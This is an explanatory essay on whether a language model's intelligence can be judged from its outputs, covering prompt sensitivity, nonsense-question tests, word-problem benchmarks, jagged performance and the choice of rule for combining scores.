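# Whether a model's intelligence is well defined when judged by its outputs

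## One fixed program, many inputs, and the argument against a single verdict

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Most people judge how intelligent a model is by its outputs, and they have reached very different conclusions, sometimes about the same model. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means, and partly because the quality of a model's answers varies from one question to the next even though the program stays the same. This variation has led some people to suspect that "how intelligent is this model?" has no single answer, at least for someone who can see only its outputs.

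### What the program is

A model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic steps and the numbers they use, called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains how training sets these weights. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to give the missing word a higher probability. Developers repeat this over web pages, books and transcripts, and usually train the model further on conversations, instructions and human ratings.

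When training stops, the weights stop changing. A pretrained model is a program whose weights training has set and which stay fixed while somebody tests it. (Specialists often keep the word for a model that has had only the first, text-predicting stage of training. Nothing below depends on that, so long as the weights stay put.)

Text comes out of the model one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the input and the output y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, then the probability of getting exactly that output is

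p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

So a fixed program can give different answers to the same question, but its mapping from an input to a set of probabilities stays the same. *TEL'M* (2024), a proposal for how to test language models, treats a model as a function from a space of prompts to a space of responses, but adds that the response may be random and hard to reproduce.

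The input domain is the set of all inputs that a user could give the model. An input is everything the model reads before it produces the next token, including the question, any instructions or examples in front of it, and the conversation so far. Two people who ask the same question after different preambles have therefore given the model different inputs. The domain is finite, because a model can read only so much text at once, but it is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of only ten tokens.

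To score an output is to attach a number to it that says how good it is as a response to that input, for instance 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Since the output is partly random, the natural score for an input is the average over the possible draws:

S(x) = Σ p(y | x) × s(x, y), summed over all outputs y

where s(x, y) is the score of output y on input x. A model that gets a sum right in seven draws out of ten has S = 0.7 on that sum. The arithmetic is trivial. Deciding what deserves a 1 can be harder, as it was for the people who tried to catch GPT-3 out.

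### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He started each session with the preamble that OpenAI suggested for question-and-answer use, which consisted of five ordinary factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 then answered many of his questions correctly, including how many eyes a giraffe and a spider have and who was president of the United States in 1801. When he asked nonsense questions, it answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

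Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by changing the preamble but not the weights. His version introduced a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense. Arram Sabeti, who was surprised that this worked, checked it in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. On the question about bonks and quoits, GPT-3 now gave the token "yo" a probability of 35.91%. The second most likely token, at 17.50%, was "A", the opening of an ordinary answer. When Sabeti typed the "A" by hand, GPT-3 still completed the answer with the claim that a quoit has two bonks.

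Sabeti then wrote a longer preamble with more examples of both kinds, set the temperature to zero and tallied the results on 51 questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of the 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed asked for the volume of a square, which also fools people. It treated 29 of the 36 sensible questions as sensible, and five of the seven it got wrong were questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Scoring took some judgement. "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" is arguably a sensible question whose answer is zero, but Sabeti counted GPT-3 as correct for calling it nonsense.

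These numbers slightly overstate GPT-3's performance. At first GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, and added two sensible ones about changing a tire and about radios. GPT-3 then explained that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and the tally counts this as a success. Sabeti also tried eight sensible questions worded like the nonsense examples. GPT-3 refused six of them, including how to spackle a wall and why Hawaii has so many rainbows, and the tally leaves them out. Some of what GPT-3 had picked up from the preamble concerned the words "how" and "rainbows" rather than whether a question made sense.

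*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* reopened the dispute in 2022 with questions that Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and complained that most people only ask the model easy questions. The LessWrong user "rictic" replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* with a one-sentence version of the "yo be real" instruction. With it, GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense ones.

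Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, was not convinced and suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual (Davis 2022). He wrote a similar prompt that allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question beyond the model's knowledge, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd but meaningful question. It also said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it did give an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis reported every question he ran with this prompt, and judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was certainly not reliable.

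So the preamble that fixed one kind of error had introduced another. That result also varied with the settings. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter got "yo be real" in response to a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents. A second commenter used the same instruction and got names, though probably wrong ones. When that commenter had the software generate 20 candidate completions at a time and keep the best, they began to get the appropriate reply that there was "no record" of things like Galileo visiting San Marino. At least one of these commenters was using text-davinci-002, a later version than the one Lacker and Sabeti had in 2020, so the results from the two years do not all describe a single fixed program. The 2020 results are clearer evidence of how one program's answers vary with its input.

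Another commenter in the thread raised a decent objection to reading much into the repaired answers. The new preamble tells the model to expect nonsense. Suppose, using the commenter's guesses, that the model starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense and the preamble raises this to 1 in 3. To reach 80% confidence, the evidence in the question then has to multiply the odds by 8, compared with about 40,000 without the preamble. Superficial cues, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in one sentence, might be enough for the factor of 8. On this view, Hofstadter's unannounced questions were the harder and more informative test. Sabeti, by contrast, concluded that success with a good prompt can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something, but failure with a bad one can't rule it out.

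GPT-3 is long obsolete. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, apparently handled Hofstadter's examples with no special preamble, and *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records that he had revised his views by mid-2023. But models kept going along with nonsense for longer than that suggests. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* (2026), models from every vendor did so at least half the time on one benchmark until the second half of 2025, when new Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of the nonsense. In May 2026, *BullshitBench v2*, by the benchmark's maintainer petergpt, listed results for the chat version of GPT-5.5 on two sets of nonsense questions. The model clearly pushed back on 8 of 55 (15%) in the older set and 34 of 100 in the newer one, so its score on what is nominally one skill differed widely between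 the two sets.

### Interviewers who disagreed

*Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2023), by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, compares three interviews with language models whose interviewers reached very different conclusions. Hofstadter and Bender were dismissive of GPT-3 after their session with it. At the other extreme, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine talked with LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, and came to believe it was sentient.

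In a Turing test, a human judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Sejnowski suggested that these conversations had run the test in reverse, with the replies reflecting the intelligence of the person asking. He told the Salk Institute (2023) that when he talks to ChatGPT, it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) criticizes the Turing test on the same grounds, arguing that the result is always subjective because the quality of the responses depends on the interviewer's intelligence.

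Three interviews are weak evidence. The interviewers used different models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from the questions and how much from the programs. One of the LessWrong commenters also noted that if Hofstadter and Bender asked their questions in a single session, the first absurd answer became part of the input for the second question, and from then on GPT-3 was continuing a text in which absurd answers were the norm. GPT-3 would then have been mirroring the transcript so far, regardless of how intelligent the interviewer was.

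Better data have appeared since, though they measure something narrower. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in January 2026 that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. The Decoder reports a correlation above 0.92 across countries. Education level here means the years of schooling a reader would need to understand the text, so it measures how sophisticated the language is, not whether the answer is correct. Correlations between national averages also tend to be higher than correlations between individual conversations. Even so, the finding fits the idea that Claude responds rather differently to people who write differently.

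In the Turing test, too, the verdict applies to a model together with a particular prompt. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at once, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), extends the result to three systems that reach at least 50% "when suitably prompted".

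A program that can keep up a conversation with a neuroscientist must be able to produce that kind of talk, even if most users never draw it out, so the mirror idea is no reason to think the model has no ability of its own. It is a reason to expect the quality of a model's answers to vary systematically with who is asking. Two careful people could therefore each test the same model at length and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

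### The argument in five steps

Together, these observations suggest an argument. It reconstructs a line of thought found in several authors, and those discussed here state parts of it, but not in this form.

1. The program is fixed. Its weights do not change between one input and the next.
2. The quality of its outputs varies widely over the input domain.
3. To judge the program as a whole by its outputs, one has to combine its scores on many inputs into one number.
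4. No way of combining them is privileged.
5. Different ways of combining them give different verdicts.

Therefore the outputs alone fix no single level of intelligence.

An aggregate is a rule that turns many scores into one number. The best score, the worst score and the average are all aggregates, and each way of weighting the inputs gives a different average.

The argument specifies a fixed program to rule out the explanation that the model itself changed. If GPT-3 had changed between Lacker's session and Cammarata's, its better performance in the second would be no more puzzling than a student's improvement after a course. The premise is true by definition for a given set of weights, but it is less certain for a product. Mitchell stresses in The Yale Review that ChatGPT and similar products are complex software systems, not just language models. Companies also replace the underlying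 model from time to time.

The argument needs quality to vary across inputs, and how widely it varies is an empirical question. If a model had the same score on every input, its best score, its worst score and every average would be equal, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. Someone could resist the third premise by publishing the list of scores without combining them. That would describe the model without giving a verdict on its level, which is more or less what the argument recommends.

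The argument depends mostly on the claim that no aggregate is privileged. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a similar claim in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that there is no non-arbitrary way to weight all possible goals and environments into one scale. The argument requires only that nothing in the outputs themselves singles out an aggregate, since a user's purpose can do so. For example, a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions about broadband has a good reason to count those questions and ignore riddles about rainbows.

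The last premise adds to the one before it, because several equally good rules might happen to agree. The nonsense questions show how such rules can disagree. Suppose the task is to tell sensible questions from nonsense, and that under Lacker's preamble GPT-3 treats every question as sensible, as it did in the exchanges he published. With the same weights and preamble, it would sort 99% of the questions correctly if 1 in 100 were nonsense, but only 50% if half were.

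The share of nonsense questions can also change which preamble ranks higher. Under Sabeti's preamble, GPT-3 was right on 81% of the sensible questions and 93% of the nonsense. It therefore does worse than under Lacker's preamble when nonsense is rare (81% against 99%) and much better when half the questions are nonsense (87% against 50%). The two preambles tie when about 17% of the questions are nonsense. The sample is small and, as noted, somewhat favors Sabeti's version, so the 17% isn't a reliable measurement. A larger sample still wouldn't determine what share of nonsense to assume.

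### Three things "ill-defined" can mean

People who accept the argument often conclude that a model's intelligence is "ill-defined". The term covers at least three claims, each of which needs different support.

"Ill-defined" can mean that no value exists. "The largest whole number" is ill-defined in this sense, because the phrase is grammatical but there is no such number. Applied to a model, the claim is that there is no such thing as its level of intelligence, so any dispute about that level is about something that doesn't exist.

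Some quantities have a value only relative to a stated choice. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at a few kilometers an hour relative to the train and perhaps two hundred relative to the ground. Both answers are definite and objective, and the question of how fast the passenger is moving seems unanswerable only when it leaves out what the speed is relative to. Intelligence judged by outputs may be the same kind of quantity, in which case any measure of it would have to specify the inputs and how they are weighted.

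It can also mean that a value exists but we cannot determine it from outputs, just as a coin in a sealed box has landed heads or tails even if we cannot look.

If the five steps are sound, they establish the relative reading, on which a verdict depends on a choice of aggregate and that choice determines the number. The stronger conclusion that no value exists needs a further premise, roughly that something counts as intelligence only if its amount doesn't depend on anyone's choices. Some people think of intelligence that way. Others are happy to say that a person is brilliant at chess and hopeless with money without giving an overall verdict, and they will see no reason to accept the further premise.

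The sealed-box reading comes from a separate source, a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses exactly like an adult human but looks up each reply in an enormous stored table. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not qualify as intelligent. The second part, from the same year, rejects purely behavioral criteria on similar grounds, because under them two systems with the same behavior can't differ in intelligence.

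If that is right, a table and a thinker could give the same output for every input in the domain. They would then get the same score under every possible aggregate. This objection applies to any judgment based on outputs, and it would hold even for a model that answered every question equally well.

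## How much one model's answers vary from input to input

The second premise of the argument is that the quality of a model's outputs varies widely from input to input. In a weak sense this is obvious, since a student or a model that scores 60% on an exam usually gets some questions right and others wrong. But people were surprised by which questions language models got wrong.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but still struggle with very simple ones. His example was whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a question a model had answered wrongly two days earlier. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, identifies a probable source for the term. Within minutes of Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick replied that he and his colleagues had written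 about a "jagged technological frontier" in September 2023, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Jaggedness means large differences in a model's performance between tasks that look similar or equally hard to people.

The paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues described a randomized experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarizes it as finding that AI help substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The AI tested is now outdated, and the result is only indirect evidence about the model because the consultants did the work. A wrong suggestion from the AI does harm only if the consultant accepts it and would have done better alone, so the experiment partly measured misplaced trust. Tests of a model by itself avoid this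 problem.

### Word problems with an irrelevant detail

The best-known of these tests is *GSM-Symbolic*, the Apple study that Mitchell describes in The Yale Review. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and replaced the names and numbers in each with blanks. They filled the blanks in 50 different ways and ran the resulting 50 versions of the test on 25 models.

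Changing the names and numbers had a modest effect. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best version of the questions than on its worst. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the originals had leaked into the training data. However, when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the significance in half of those eight cases.

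A stable average can still hide a lot of variation in individual answers, and the spread between versions gives a rough idea of how much. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right. If the model either always or never solved each question, all 50 scores would be identical. If instead its successes on different questions are independent, the variance of its score on a 100-question version is

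(1/100²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), summed over the 100 questions

The spread reported for Gemma2-9B is about 3 points. If that is a standard deviation, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 0.09, and the chance that two randomly chosen versions of one question get different marks is twice that, about 18%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a spread of 1.9 points, the chance is about 7%. Some of these differences will come from harder arithmetic rather than trivial changes.

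The more famous part of the study added a detail to each question that sounds relevant but makes no difference. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model in the table, all of them from 2024:

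| Model | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. Another explanation is that the models treated the details as relevant because people usually mention things in a question for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post on a rerun from March 2026, tested this idea. Apple never released its irrelevant-detail questions, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, then tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. At first the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then audited the details and classed only 117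 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". On the remaining 117, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The recovery seems to come from the changed questions, since GPT-4o, one of the models Apple originally tested, recovered too. The post instead presents it as showing that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. Newer models still went wrong on the unaudited questions, though a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question may not be an error.

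Ambiguity probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it, because few people would doubt that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. One weakness of the audit is that a language model carried it out and may have discarded the details that confuse language models.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, examined the internal workings of an older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and traced its errors on questions of this kind to the stage where it chooses which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. When they amplified a few of the components responsible by a single multiplier, without retraining, the model got 51% of the failed questions right. At least in this model, many of the failures did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

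### Rewording the question

Other researchers change only a question's wording or layout. *Promptception* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which formatting alone changed performance by up to 40%, and rephrasing changed it by up to 45% for some models.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Many tests check for an answer in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of checking its reply, so a correct answer in unexpected words can count as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the right thing. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points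 under rigid scoring and half a point with the judge.

However, Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and only 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. The figure was 88% for a set of short factual questions and 52% for a set of hard science questions. The temperature was zero, so the differences should come from the wording rather than chance. Average scores stay steady because the new correct answers under a different template roughly offset the new mistakes. Wording therefore matters when someone asks a single hard question, even though it can mostly be ignored when comparing models on a thousand questions.

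*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes models as extremely sensitive to minor rephrasing. It cites, among other studies, one from 2024 that Hua and colleagues criticize for rigid scoring, so it is not entirely independent evidence. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives a more moderate account in its review of earlier work. It reports that larger models are comparatively robust, but that the worst wording still substantially lowers the performance of even strong models and is hard to predict.

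### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread online in early 2026 is a clearer test of newer models. According to The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026), the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The popular version replaces the repair shop with a car wash.

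Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put that version to each model ten times. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 gave it seven times and Kimi K2.5 five times, though the input was identical each time. Another 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never gave it. Answers alone can also make a model look better than it is. Perplexity's Sonar Pro said "drive" four times, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes.

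The preamble matters a great deal here, as it did for GPT-3. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 20 trials per prompt. The model scored 0% on the bare question and 85% when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. In a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model answered correctly in all 100 trials when given that reasoning framework alone. When the framework was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

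The car wash question is famous enough that developers could have trained on it, so similar traps are more informative. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The researchers kept requests that had already tripped up a strong model, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Opus 4.7's results still varied considerably by type of trap. It avoided 63.1% of the traps that broke a rule, but 30.3% of those in which a tool lacked a necessary property.

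Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. They examined cases where a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, and found that it could often state the relevant fact once they removed the original task. This is good evidence for those cases, but weaker evidence for the 31% of requests on which Opus 4.7 carried out the whole task without objecting.

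### Theorems and clock faces in late 2026

Models' best answers have improved a lot since Karpathy's post. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao's "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" described a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. It shows that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

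AI models have continued to fail at some simple tasks even as they achieved these results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In September 2026, three researchers let AI models drive a Toyota Corolla around a short course of cones in a parking lot. The Greek motoring site 4troxoi reports in *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο* that eight of the 11 attempts covered no more than 11% of the course. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second try.

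In *This is DEFINITELY worth $2 trillion*, Berenson describes a failure from the same autumn. His daughter gave Claude a ninth-grade geometry problem with a diagram. Claude did the algebra correctly but mistook a 75-degree angle for a 105-degree one, and defended the mistake when she questioned it. Berenson contrasts this with the Jacobian counterexample, but he doesn't say which version of Claude she used, and it may well have been a weaker model than Fable.

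Many comparisons of this kind have the same problem. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy points out that people who mock AI's blunders have often used free or outdated models, while those who are impressed have used the latest ones. A theorem from one model and a misread clock from another can't show how much a single model's answers vary, and neither can the interviews with GPT-3 and LaMDA. The evidence for that variation comes from tests that hold the model fixed, such as those that gave Sonnet 4.6 different preambles or Opus 4.7 different traps.

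The failures on the clock, the cones and the angle all involve seeing, and those on the car wash traps involve misdirection. A model could be poor at seeing and at handling misdirection and still be reliable on plainly worded text.

### Where the unevenness comes from

One proposed cause is uneven training. According to online notes on Karpathy's account, he suggested that developers reward models heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, so models improve most in those areas. According to the same notes, he also suggested that abilities depend on what developers happen to include in the data, and that the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came largely from somebody at OpenAI adding a lot of chess games. Gans builds a formal model on a similar idea, in which answers are reliable near scattered points of knowledge and worse in the gaps between them.

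The other main proposal is that models respond to cues about what sort of text should come next. Marcus gave an early version of this in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*. In his example, a prompt about churros as surgical tools led GPT to output the claim that their compact size allows greater precision. Marcus called the answer a pastiche of things that people really say about small instruments, which is why it was both fluent and absurd. "50 meters" may similarly be a cue for the many texts that recommend walking short distances.

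The experiments support the second proposal more directly, because changing the prompt can correct an answer without retraining the model. But the two proposals are compatible, because training determines which cues a model responds to. A model trained on more examples of errands that require a car might not need the extra prompt.

### Whether people are any different

Most people surveyed answered the car wash question correctly, though a common objection to it is that people would fail it too. Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". That is about as good as GPT-5, better than most of the models and worse than the best seven.

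But the two kinds of percentage measure different things. Each person answered only once, so the 28.5% who got it wrong could be people who would always get it wrong or people who weren't paying attention, whereas a model that fails ten times out of ten has a consistent blind spot. Mirzadeh and colleagues also remark that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as much as their models did, but they tested no schoolchildren. Teachers have long known that if you tell children how many sheep and goats are on a ship and ask the captain's age, many will add up the animals.

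Models' errors seem to follow a different pattern from people's. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, and that this doesn't hold for AI. For example, a person who could find a counterexample to a famous conjecture could almost certainly read a clock, but the same may not be true of a model. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

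It is harder to say whether models vary more than people. Jaggedness compares tasks that look equally hard to people, so people will tend to look smooth by that measure. If we ranked tasks by how hard they are for a pocket calculator, people would look very jagged, since they can recognize a friend in a crowd but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. The argument doesn't depend on whether models vary more. But people's scores also differ between inputs, so if the argument shows that a model has no single level of intelligence, it also casts doubt on the idea that a person has one.

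## Judging by the best answer, the worst answer or the average

Anyone who wants one verdict on a model with uneven scores has to choose a rule for combining them. In practice, people mostly use four kinds of rule. S(x) is again the model's score on input x, here always between 0 and 1.

- The maximum is the highest S(x) anywhere in the input domain.
- The minimum is the lowest S(x) anywhere in the input domain.
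- A weighted mean is Σ w(x) × S(x), summed over all inputs. The weights w(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Together they form the input distribution, which says how much, or how often, each input counts.
- A quantile is the score that marks off a given share of the inputs. The 10th percentile is the lowest score t such that inputs scoring t or less carry at least 10% of the weight, and the median does the same for 50%.

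In a made-up example, the whole domain consists of mathematical proofs and everyday puzzles like the car wash puzzle. Model A scores 0.99 on every proof and 0.50 on every puzzle. Model B scores 0.70 on every proof and 0.80 on every puzzle.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.80 | A |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean, 40% proofs | 0.696 | 0.760 | B |
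| Mean, 60% proofs | 0.794 | 0.740 | A |
| Median, 40% proofs | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Median, 60% proofs | 0.99 | 0.70 | A |
| 10th percentile, 40% or 60% proofs | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |

If proofs carry a share w of the weight, A's mean is 0.50 + 0.49w and B's is 0.80 − 0.10w. The two are equal when w = 0.30/0.59, so A has the higher mean only if proofs carry more than about 51% of the weight. A has the higher median if proofs carry more than 50%, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. With 60% proofs, A's median would still be 0.99 if its puzzle score fell from 0.50 to zero.

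Judging a model by its maximum or minimum score has problems when the domain is as large as a language model's, although neither needs weights and so both seem to avoid the arbitrary choice that an average requires.

### The best answer, and who supplied it

A correct proof is hard to produce by accident, so one good proof seems to be evidence of intelligence that no number of bad answers can cancel. But judging models by their best answer to any input barely separates them, because almost every model gets full marks when asked to repeat the word "cat". The best answer is informative only if someone restricts the inputs to hard tasks, so this method still requires choosing inputs.

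Even on one hard task, the user can put almost anything in front of the question. The best case for a task t is then

best(t) = the maximum of S(z followed by t), over all preambles z

Researchers call the search for a good z elicitation. One problem is that z can contain the ability itself. For example, if a code interpreter, a program that reads and runs source code, is given the source of a strong chess engine followed by a position, it prints a move that a grandmaster would struggle to match. By the best-case rule, the interpreter is one of the world's best chess players. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the interpreter would run a terrible chess program just as accurately, and given a strong Go engine it would be one of the world's best Go players.

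The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a chess bot by connecting GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, to a chess website through a program that only relayed the model's moves. The bot could beat Carlini, a casual player. The interpreter plays far better chess, but its chess comes from the input, whereas GPT-3.5's comes from its weights. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) raises the possibility that when people build agents by prompting GPT, most of the agents' intelligence also comes from the model. A best score alone can't show how much the prompt contributed.

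One remedy is to charge for the information in the prompt:

charged score = the maximum of S(z followed by t) − c × length(z), over all preambles z

Suppose the penalty c is 0.0001 per character. The prompt "Play the best move for White" then lowers the score by less than 0.003. A prompt containing a 50,000-character chess engine lowers it by 5, which is more than the highest possible score, so the interpreter no longer ranks highest. If the interpreter came with a chess engine in its standard library, a short command would be enough to run it, and the interpreter would rank highest again. That seems right, since the engine would then be part of the program being judged.

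Penalizing a preamble for its length has two weaknesses. The outputs don't determine the penalty rate c, and if c is low enough, the interpreter wins again. Length is also a poor measure of help, because the four characters "e2e4" can give away the whole answer to one position. A tester can address the second weakness by writing the preamble before anyone has seen the questions and keeping it the same for many of them. The one-sentence "yo be real" instruction for GPT-3 largely passes, because it was short and didn't say which questions were nonsense. A fixed preamble still needs the length penalty, because a chess engine also works on positions its programmers never saw.

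### The worst answer

*General intelligence test*, a LessWrong post, proposes the opposite standard. It defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment, or has "no domains of stupidity". It treats a Turing test as an attempt to catch a machine being stupid, and argues that the tester should be free to pick any task and shouldn't announce it, because a developer who knows the questions in advance can build something that does very well on them.

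Commenters objected that people fail this test. One asked how a person would cope in a world where whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again. Another thought people would notice the pattern and adjust. A third said such exotic cases are unnecessary, because people do badly even at mundane novel tasks, such as finding a typo in an HTML file. If no person or machine meets the definition, it seems to have little use.

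The post grants that humans are stupid in many domains, and treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. Groups of people with computers and enough time have more of it than individuals do. This position is sensible, but it no longer judges a system by its worst performance. Measuring how far a system avoids stupidity requires deciding what counts as a domain and how much weight each domain gets, then reporting the weighted share in which the system does acceptably, which is close to a quantile.

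A language model's minimum score over all possible inputs is about as uninformative as its maximum. There are so many inputs that every current model presumably scores zero on some of them, so they all tie. The minimum makes more sense over a limited set of inputs when an opponent chooses the question or when one bad failure would outweigh many successes, and someone in either position should prefer model B.

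### Averages that punish weakness

Between the average and the minimum lies a continuous family of rules called power means. For n scores s₁, …, sₙ with equal weights,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the geometric mean is used there. If proofs and puzzles count equally, model A wins by 0.784 to 0.752 at p = 2, loses narrowly by 0.745 to 0.750 at p = 1, and loses clearly by 0.664 to 0.747 at p = −1. So the choice of p can change which model ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on the weights.

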